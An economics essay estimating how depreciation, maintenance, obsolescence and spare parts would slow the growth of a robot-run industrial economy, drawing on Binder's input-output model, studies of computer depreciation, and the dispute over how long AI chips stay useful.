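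Parts that already wear out quickly are still worth making more durable. In a fleet growing at *g* = 0.65, a pair of robot hands that lasted a year would be worth up to about $13,600, nine times as much as a $1,500 pair that lasts a month. If the fleet weren't growing, the longer-lasting pair would be worth up to $18,000, or 12 times as much as the $1,500 pair. Growth is therefore a reason to build cheaper frames and buildings, but only a weak reason to accept hands that wear out quickly.

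### What limits cheap design

Much of a machine's cost doesn't depend on how long it has to last. A foundation has to carry the same weight on its first day as in its thirtieth year, and a power line needs enough metal to carry its current without overheating. Furnace bricks fail abruptly if they are too thin for the heat. A lathe needs a heavy bed to be stiff enough to cut accurately, however soon its owner plans to scrap it.

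These requirements lower the effective α. If they make 60 percent of a machine's cost independent of its life and the rest follows the 0.3 rule, a 1 percent longer life adds only 0.12 percent to the total cost. The best life at 70 percent growth is then nearly five years instead of three.

Light buildings may offer an extra saving because they go up faster. In Binder's calculations, business buildings make up about 36 percent of capital and account for most of the cost of construction delays. At 70 percent growth, resources committed six months earlier are worth 42 percent more, so a shed has a large advantage over a concrete factory at the same price if it is ready half a year sooner. Some steps are hard to speed up, since concrete needs time to harden and a new furnace lining cracks if it heats up too quickly. The hottest plants in the solar design take up to five weeks to build and start,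 which is about a tenth of a one-year life.

Short-lived machines also stop production lines more often. Suppose a line has 20 machines and stops whenever one fails. It stops about twice per year of running if the machines last ten years on average, and about ten times if they last two. With α at 0.3, the two-year machines cost 38 percent less to buy.

When a replacement takes two days, the line with two-year machines loses 5 percent of its time, compared with 1 percent for the other line. At 70 percent growth, its equipment still costs 15 percent less per unit of output, including replacements. When a replacement takes two weeks, it loses 28 percent of its time, compared with 7 percent for the other line, and its equipment costs 5 percent more per unit of output. If the machines wore out at a predictable age, owners could avoid some stoppages by replacing them on a schedule. Cheap designs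 with uneven quality would make that harder.

Scrap is a smaller problem than it might seem while the fleet is growing fast. At 70 percent growth, a fleet of three-year machines has to build 14 percent more machines each year than a fleet of 12-year machines. But if each three-year machine contains a third less material, in line with its lower price, the three-year fleet uses a quarter less material in total.

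The advantage reverses when growth stops. A fleet of constant size would have to replace a third of its machines every year if they lasted three years, compared with a twelfth if they lasted 12, and would use 2.6 times as much material. Much longer-lived machines would then be best, but the machines already in use would all be short-lived, so the owners would have to pay for one more round of replacements while they switched to durable designs.

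According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, supplying 100 terawatts, more than five times the world's present energy use, with solar equipment that lasts one year would take 88 million tons of copper and 9 million tons of iodine. Keeping the system at that size would take the same amounts again every year. Without recycling, this would use up today's copper reserves in 11 years. Iodine reserves, at 6.3 million tons, would not be enough for even the first set of panels, although seawater contains much more iodine that would cost more to extract.

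## Machines overtaken by better designs

Suppose an owner buys a robot for $30,000, and a year later a new model does the same work for $15,000. Nobody will now pay more than $15,000 for the old robot, even if it runs as well as it did when new. This loss in value matters to the owner, who may have borrowed to buy the robot and now competes with people who paid half as much. But the robot still makes as many goods as before, so the physical stock of machines has not shrunk.

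### When to scrap a robot that still works

Better designs shrink the stock of machines only if owners scrap their old ones. In *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, Whelan models this decision for computers. A firm retires a machine when the value of its output no longer covers the cost of supporting it. The purchase price doesn't matter, because the firm can't recover it by scrapping the machine.

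Suppose a new robot earns 75 percent of its purchase price a year and costs 5 percent of that price a year to maintain. Suppose also that better designs lower the price of the robot's work, so its earnings fall by 30 percent a year. After *T* years it earns 0.75 × 0.7^*T* of its purchase price a year. Its earnings fall below its upkeep after about 7.6 years, and it is scrapped. By then, a fleet that doubles every year has grown nearly 200-fold, so replacing the scrapped robots takes about 0.5 percent of new production.

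Owners would keep their robots longer if upkeep also became cheaper, as it might once robots do the repairs. If the cost of upkeep fell by 15 percent a year, the same robot would be worth running for nearly 14 years.

### Used computers

Computers are the classic case of machines that lose value while they still work. In work published in 1989 and 1994, the economist Stephen Oliner studied the prices of used IBM mainframes, storage devices, printers and terminals. Statisticians used his results in the US national accounts, which by 1997 depreciated mainframes by 30 percent a year, compared with 12 percent for metalworking machinery.

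Whelan argues that little of this was wear. IBM sold the equipment with maintenance contracts and repaired or replaced whatever wore out, so its customers bore almost none of that cost. Depreciation rates also rose over the years, although computers had probably become more reliable. His model best fits Oliner's figures for mainframes and terminals when it assumes no physical decay, and those for storage devices when it assumes decay of 6 percent a year. The figures for printers, however, fit a constant decay of 35 percent and show no sign of obsolescence.

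If most of the lost value was due to obsolescence, the official figures understated the amount of computing equipment that firms could still use. Whelan estimates that in 1997 the working stock of storage devices was 24 percent larger than the official figure, and the working stock of mainframes was 72 percent larger.

*Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, 2004) compared the new and used prices of 1,170 Compaq and Gateway personal computer models. On average, the computers had lost 77 percent of their value by the time they were resold. About half of the loss came from the falling price of equivalent new computers. Most of the rest came from old computers failing to keep up with new software and hardware, and from an immediate drop of about a fifth on resale. Ageing accounted for a loss of only about 7 percent. Without the measures of obsolescence, the estimated loss from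 ageing was 13 to 24 percent a year, which a forecaster could easily mistake for wear. The data exclude computers that owners threw away.

The yearly depreciation rate also depends on how much of the loss in value statisticians attribute to cheaper new models. Doms, Dunn and colleagues (2004), in *How Fast do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, found that a computer loses about half its remaining value each year. They count the part caused by cheaper new models as revaluation and only the rest as depreciation, which averages 22 percent a year over the first five years. Using the government's price index, which falls more slowly, raises depreciation to 34 percent for the same computers and resale prices.

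Computers are an extreme case. Whelan expects a large gap between the value of a stock of machines and the work it can do only where technology changes quickly, which has not been true of most machine tools. If AI sped up the design of robots and factory equipment, their resale prices could fall more like those of computers.

### The dispute over AI chips

Investors are having a similar argument about the chips that run AI. Owners of large data centres used to write off servers over three or four years, but most now use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). A longer assumed life spreads the cost over more years and raises reported profits today. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the assumed lives in companies' latest annual reports. These figures cover servers and, in most cases, networking equipment, because none of the companies reports AI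 chips separately.

| Company | Assumed life | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some equipment | Cut some from 6 to 5 years in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None stated |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 to 6 years in January 2023 |

Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for its equipment on the same day that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon attributed its change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025, while Meta's change reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion.

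The investor Michael Burry accuses the industry of assuming useful lives that are too long and estimates that it will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded. He argues that companies use similar chips differently, so the chips' useful lives can reasonably differ, and that a company that assumes too long a life eventually has to report the loss. Amazon, for example, took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early. But Cooper thinks depreciation in an asset's early years may be too low because US accounting rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately.

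Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. But *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, so working chips don't prove that the accounts are right. The accounts matter much less for physical growth.

Resale prices support the critics' view that old chips lose value quickly. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports eBay prices for two Nvidia chips. By March 2026 the V100, which the paper dates to 2018, had fallen by 99.4 percent to $60, an average loss of 48 percent a year. The A100, from 2020, had fallen by 84 percent to $1,900, an average of 27 percent a year. Yet the researchers ran a large language model on V100s, so the chips could still do useful work after losing nearly all their resale value.

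The V100 is probably close to the point where owners should scrap it. Running one around the clock at 300 watts, with electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, costs about $260 a year, more than four times the price of the chip. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, is far from that point. In September 2026 it rented for $3.28 an hour (정 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*), about half the rent of the newer B200. Even if the H100 and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, electricity would cost only a twentieth of the H100's rent.

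Chip rents depend on shortages as well as technology. Rent for the H100 rose 22 percent in a month because companies could not get enough newer chips. Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that by late November it had risen nearly 60 percent in a year, though some analysts thought this might reflect tighter credit. Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. A year of high rents is therefore weak evidence that chips will keep earning rent for six years.

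There is better evidence on how long chips physically last. Chips in the French supercomputer Jean Zay are busy 85 to 94 percent of the time for five or six years, then do lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that heat may wear out chips faster in some data centres, but also finds that a new data centre typically earns back its cost within a few quarters, long before wear or obsolescence would end its life.

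### When obsolescence slows physical growth

An old robot takes up power and floor space that a better one could use. Suppose a new design does twice the work of the old one with the same space and power. On an empty site, 100 new robots add the work of 200 old ones. On a full site, they must replace 100 old robots, so they add the work of only 100 old ones. A scarce part limits the gain in the same way if an old robot needs, for example, a gearbox that could go into a new one.

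Old machines also become more expensive to run when the things they depend on disappear. Geske and colleagues give the example of steam engines, which are useless without water towers. Microwave ovens need only electricity, so they have hardly become obsolete even though new ones are much cheaper. In Geske and colleagues' data, being one processor generation behind had little effect on a computer's value, but being two behind cut it almost in half. A robot could lose support in the same way if its maker stopped producing its gearboxes or if its computer could not run new control software, although in the second case the owner might need to replace only the computer.

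The table applies these costs to the robot whose earnings fall by 30 percent a year. It assumes that losing parts support raises upkeep to 20 percent of the original price, or that the robot's power and space could earn 20 percent in another use. The last two columns give the share of new robots that replace scrapped ones.

| What the robot has to earn each year | Age when scrapped | Fleet doubling yearly | Fleet growing 10% a year |
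|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for upkeep | 7.6 years | 0.5% | 47% |
| 20% for upkeep without parts support | 3.7 years | 8% | 69% |
| 5% for upkeep and 20% for power and space | 3.1 years | 12% | 73% |

Replacing robots early therefore takes a fairly small share of a fast-growing fleet's production. But a serious shortage of power or space would probably also slow the fleet's growth, and replacements would then take a much larger share. Owners could reduce the loss by moving old robots to places where power and space are plentiful, much as Jean Zay's operators give its old chips lighter work. New machines also don't always fit where the old ones were. Rajgopal notes that new chips may need new buildings, power supplies and cooling.

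Factories also have to retool for each new design with new molds, dies and fixtures, and production lines often have to stop while robots install them. Suppose a fleet redesigns its machines once a year, each change stops production for a month, and the discarded tooling is worth 3 percent of the stock. With the usual upkeep, a redesign has to raise the gross production rate by 13 percent at *a* = 0.8, or by 22 percent at *a* = 0.25, for the fleet to grow as fast that year as it would have without the change. Smaller improvements can still be worthwhile if the design stays in production for several years, since the factory retools only once.

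Fast growth makes retooling easier. A fleet that doubles every year has to build as many factories in the next year as it already has, so it can make the new design in the new factories and leave the old production lines running. But the fleet then contains more versions of each machine and needs more spare parts.

Investors may put off buying machines if they expect much better ones soon. Suppose equivalent machines become 30 percent cheaper every year and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. At *a* = 0.8, machines bought for $100 earn $75 after running upkeep in the first year and are then worth $63. The buyer has $138, compared with $100 from waiting. At *a* = 0.25, the buyer has only $83 and would have done better to wait. An individual owner can save the money for next year, but if everyone waited, factories would sit idle and the economy would lose a year of their production.

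US businesses kept buying computers while prices were plunging, rather than waiting. Their real spending on computing equipment grew by an average of 44 percent a year between 1992 and 1998, according to Whelan. The computers presumably earned enough to make up for their rapid loss of value, as the fast fleet's machines do.

### The gain from better designs

The same progress that makes old machines obsolete also lets a fleet build new ones with fewer resources. In the original example, 1,000 robots make goods worth 800 robots a year. If a new design halves the goods needed for a robot and its share of the factories and tools, the same output is enough for 1,600 new robots. The old robots contribute fully to this gain because the goods they make can be used to build the new design. Even if upkeep still uses as many goods as before and 100 robots wear out, the doubling time falls from 13 months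 to six.

The gain is this large only if most kinds of machinery and buildings improve. Robots make up 1.4 percent of output in Binder's economy, so halving the cost of robots alone would save less than 1 percent of output.

Official depreciation rates include obsolescence, so a growth forecast that subtracts the full rate while holding *a* constant counts the loss from better designs but not the gain. Suppose half of a machine tool's 14 percent yearly depreciation is obsolescence. With running upkeep at 5 percent, subtracting 7 percent for depreciation instead of 14 shortens the doubling time from 13.6 to 12.2 months at *a* = 0.8, and from 11.6 to 5.3 years at *a* = 0.25.

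## Growth estimates with upkeep counted

Published estimates of how fast a robot economy could grow differ in how much upkeep they already include. Some leave out depreciation, and others include both depreciation and repairs. Subtracting the same 15 percent from all of them would count some of the wear twice.

### Estimates from factories and single robots

Forethought bases its main estimate on US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value added with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Its appendix mistakenly gives both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) Dividing value added by capital gives 0.48 a year, so factories produce value equal to their capital in about two years, which Forethought takes as the doubling time. But if owners reinvest continuously, new factories start producing before the two years are up, and the capital stock doubles in 1.4 years.

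Forethought doesn't subtract depreciation. If the stock loses 8 percent of its value a year, slightly less than the middle estimate for a mixed fleet, growth falls to 0.40 a year and doubling takes 1.7 years. Purchased repairs need no further deduction because value added already excludes them. But value added includes the wages of factories' own repair crews, whose work robots would have to take over. Subtracting another 2 percent of the stock a year for that work would raise the doubling time to 1.8 years.

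Forethought then shortens its estimated doubling time by a factor of two to four, because it expects very capable AI to run factories much better than people do. At twice the output per dollar of capital, 8 percent depreciation lengthens the doubling time from 8.6 to 9.4 months. At four times the output, depreciation adds less than a week.

Forethought's second estimate compares a humanoid's earnings with its cost. A robot that works three times the hours of a $40,000-a-year labourer, at twice the pace, earns $240,000 a year and pays back its $100,000 cost in five months. But that cost includes only a small yearly charge for the factory that built the robot. If owners spread the factory's cost over ten years but the fleet doubles in one, they have to cover ten years of factory charges in a single year. Owners of a fast-growing fleet therefore spend little on replacing old factories but far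 more on new ones than today's prices reflect. This correction raises Forethought's estimate to one to two years, before allowing for cheaper management and design by AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) do count upkeep in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Their robot also costs $100,000, and it replaces $250,000 of human work a year. They deduct $25,000 of that for electricity, computing, maintenance and other depreciation. If owners reinvested the remaining $225,000, the number of robots would double in 3.7 months, compared with 3.3 months if the robots cost nothing to run.

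At the computing prices in Binder's model, and with electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, power and computing would take about $6,000 of the $25,000. The other $19,000 would cover 5 percent maintenance and the 14 percent depreciation of a robot that lasts 12 years. That $19,000 is reasonable for a robot working ordinary hours but probably too low for one that hardly ever stops. But doubling the whole allowance to $50,000 would lengthen the doubling time only to 4.2 months. A bigger weakness is that the estimate bases the robot's earnings on human wages, which would no longer determine them once robots were common.

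MacAskill and Moorhouse also give the example of automated factories that could double in two years. If three-quarters of them built more factories, the total would double about every two and a half years. The example has no separate term for wear. If the two-year figure is a gross rate, losing 8 percent of the factories to wear each year would add another year to the doubling time.

### Estimates from growth models

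*Explosive growth from AI automation* includes depreciation in its equations but drops it from the main calculation, assuming depreciation rates are far below 30 percent a year. It finds that if an AI worker costs $15,000, saving 20 percent of output is enough for the economy to grow by 30 percent a year. A footnote adds that even with depreciation of about 30 percent, saving 40 percent of output would be enough, a saving rate some East Asian countries have reached.

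The footnote is right because investment has to cover both growth and wear, so the required saving rate is proportional to *g* + *δ*. With 10 percent depreciation, that rate is 27 percent. But the review's estimate of what an AI worker costs assumes that a chip lasts three years, which implies losing about a third of the AI hardware each year. If other capital lost 5 percent a year, the required rate would be about 35 percent. Wear therefore has a non-negligible effect in this model but doesn't rule out explosive growth.

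*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, already subtracts depreciation. Its default rate is 6.5 percent a year, with a range of 0.3 to 20 percent.

### Binder's input–output model

*The AI Industrial Explosion* treats wear in the most detail. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, Binder's table *A* lists the goods and services the industry uses up, table *B* lists the equipment and buildings it needs, and table *D* lists the equipment and buildings that wear out.

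An economy with one industry shows how the tables fit together. Suppose making a dollar of output a year takes 80 cents of capital, a tenth of which wears out each year.

| Use of each dollar of output | Amount |
|---|---|
| Materials and energy (*A*) | 36 cents |
| Purchased repairs, spare parts and cutting tools (*A*) | 4 cents |
| Replacing worn-out capital (*D*) | 8 cents |
| Left for new capital | 52 cents |

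Output after materials is 64 cents, or 0.8 of the 80 cents of capital. Running upkeep is 0.05 of capital and depreciation is 0.10. All three rates are the same as in the fleet of 1,000 robots. Subtracting upkeep and depreciation leaves 52 cents, which adds 65 percent to the capital, so the economy grows by 65 percent a year.

With many industries, the same accounting becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

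where *x* is the list of every industry's output. Output has to cover the inputs used up, the replacements and the new capital. If people consume nothing, the fastest steady growth comes from the one mix of industries in which all of them can expand at the same rate *g*. With too many steel mills and too few machine shops, for example, steel would pile up while the mills waited for equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find this mix and its growth rate.

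Binder applies the equation to 398 industries in the US tables for 2017, plus one that makes robots and one that sells computing. He adds roads, water systems and public power to the capital that businesses own, which raises the total from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Equipment typically depreciates by 10 to 20 percent a year and structures by 2 to 4 percent, depending on the industry.

When plants run longer hours, the model divides only the capital and depreciation needed per dollar of output by the increase in production. The table shows how the growth rate changes as Binder adds each cost.

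| Costs included | Today's hours | Emergency hours | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, capital and depreciation | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Materials in a half-built factory produce nothing, so at a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a six-month wait raises the effective cost of a building by about a third. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies these delays to replacements too, since a replacement steel beam takes as long to make as the original.

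The bottom row already accounts for most upkeep, because table *D* covers replacement, table *A* covers purchased repairs, and the cost of robots covers the work of in-house crews. Subtracting another 15 percent for upkeep would count most of it twice, cutting the rate at emergency hours from 0.59 to 0.44 and raising the doubling time from 14 to 19 months.

These estimates leave out two smaller costs. The capital table covers equipment and structures but not stocks of spare parts, and depreciation doesn't rise with running hours. Adding spares worth 4 percent of the capital and Binder's adjustment for wear that rises with use would lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to about 15 at emergency hours, and from 9 months to about 10 at 168 hours a week.

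The result isn't specific to the United States. With free labour and today's hours, a coarser version of the model gives growth rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the US at 0.54. It also gives much higher rates for Ireland and the United Kingdom, which Binder attributes to problems with the data.

### A combined upkeep budget

An estimate that starts from a gross production rate must subtract every kind of upkeep. The next table combines the ranges for depreciation, maintenance, consumables and spares. Consumables have their own row, so *m* here covers only maintenance and the parts it uses.

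| Type of upkeep | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation (*δ*), share of stock per year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Maintenance and parts (*m*), share of stock per year | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Consumables (*c*), share of output | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Stock of spares (*k*), share of the fleet's value | 2% | 4% | 6% |

The low maintenance figure is what a very well-run mixed economy might achieve, and the high one is slightly above the F-35A's full sustainment cost. The high depreciation rate allows for many short-lived robots. With full reinvestment, the growth rate is

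*g* = [(1 − *c*)*a* − *m* − *δ*]/(1 + *k*)

The next table gives the doubling time, with the share of output that upkeep and spares take in brackets.

| Gross rate (*a*) | No upkeep | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.8 years | 4.0 years (31%) | 8.0 years (65%) | Fleet shrinks |
| 0.8 | 10.4 months | 11.9 months (13%) | 14.0 months (26%) | 19.5 months (47%) |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 4.5 months (7%) | 4.9 months (15%) | 5.6 months (25%) |

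For the fleet with *a* = 0.8, the central budget adds less than four months to the doubling time, and even the high budget doesn't double that time. If people consumed half of what remained after maintenance and consumables, the doubling time under the central budget would be 2.8 years.

The central budget probably overstates upkeep a little, because maintenance figures already include some consumables. It also assumes that young machines wear out as often as old ones. If machines instead had fixed lives of 12 years or more, the central doubling time at *a* = 0.8 would be about 12 months.

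The high budget is unlikely to go with the slowest fleet, because machines that lose 20 percent of their value a year from running day and night also produce more, which raises *a*.

The next table compares the four types of upkeep by varying each from its low to its high value while holding the other three at their central values.

| Upkeep that varies | Doubling time at *a* = 0.8 | Doubling time at *a* = 0.25 |
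|---|---|---|
| Depreciation, 5% to 20% | 12.9 to 16.7 months | 5.1 years to shrinking |
| Maintenance and parts, 2% to 10% | 13.3 to 15.2 months | 6 to 18 years |
| Consumables, 2% to 6% | 13.6 to 14.4 months | 7.6 to 8.5 years |
| Spares, 2% to 6% | 13.7 to 14.3 months | 7.9 to 8.2 years |

Depreciation is the most important kind of upkeep, but the gross production rate, *a*, matters more than all four kinds combined. With the central upkeep budget, halving *a* from 0.8 to 0.4 lengthens the doubling time from 14 to 37 months, which is a much bigger increase than switching to the high budget causes.

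The gross rate could also be lower or higher. Binder finds that replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs, would cut growth at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, before counting construction delays. He also estimates that production methods chosen to suit cheap robot labour could raise growth to between 1 and 2 a year.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that the US economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because industry now uses more machinery per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill employed more workers but needed less equipment per ton of steel, so its methods would suit an economy with plenty of robots. They would probably also leave less equipment to maintain.

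### What critics could still dispute

US industry averages describe factories where people do much of the work. The 2017 tables contain no industry that makes humanoid robots, so Binder approximates one with a mixture of machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical manufacturing. Nobody has measured the upkeep of robots in an economy where they do every job.

Even a large error in the estimate of robot wear would have a limited effect on growth, because robots are a small part of the capital. Binder assumes that replacing a dollar of physical labour a year takes 10 cents' worth of robots. If physical labour is a fifth of the cost of output, each dollar of annual output requires 2 cents' worth of robots. Replacing them every six months would cost 4 cents a year, which would lower growth by about 5 percentage points in the one-industry example. In a harsher test, Binder makes both robots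 and computing ten times as expensive. Growth at emergency hours then falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, before counting mining costs and delays, and the economy still doubles in a year and a half.

A missing part is a more serious problem, because the tables measure goods in dollars and group many different products into one industry. In the model, an extra dollar of ordinary gears can make up for a missing dollar of precision gearboxes, but ordinary gears can't replace the precision gearbox in a robot's knee. If every new robot needs a certain gearbox and gearbox output doubles every two years, robot output can't keep doubling every year, even if upkeep takes only 5 percent of production.

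Actual production is growing unevenly. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière find that output of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, was on course to double in eight years. Weak demand could explain the slow growth in arms, so it isn't evidence of a physical limit. But the gap means the fast growth of humanoid output is weak evidence of how fast humanoid suppliers can expand.

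A shortage of skills can also stop growth without adding much to upkeep costs, for example when a fleet runs out of human technicians. Binder argues that people freed from other jobs could fill such gaps. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling every 14 months, that would take about five years. This works only if displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks, which may be the hardest ones.

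Binder's growth rates also apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Machinery is about 1 percent of US output today and would have to reach 17 percent. During the change, Binder expects investors to build robots and automated factories with resources that would otherwise have gone into consumption or replacing worn-out equipment. Even so, he estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

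The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that the growth models depend on output rising at least in proportion to capital, and that growth eventually fades if output rises even slightly more slowly. It also argues that owners probably could not keep spending all their income on more capital, because production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse.

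Wear would stop growth early only if diminishing returns were strong. If output per machine fell by about 7 percent with each doubling, twice the fall in the earlier scarce-land example, a fleet that started at *a* = 0.8 with central upkeep could still double about 24 times. But heavy consumption could stop the same fleet's growth at once if people reinvested less than 14 percent of what remained after maintenance and consumables.
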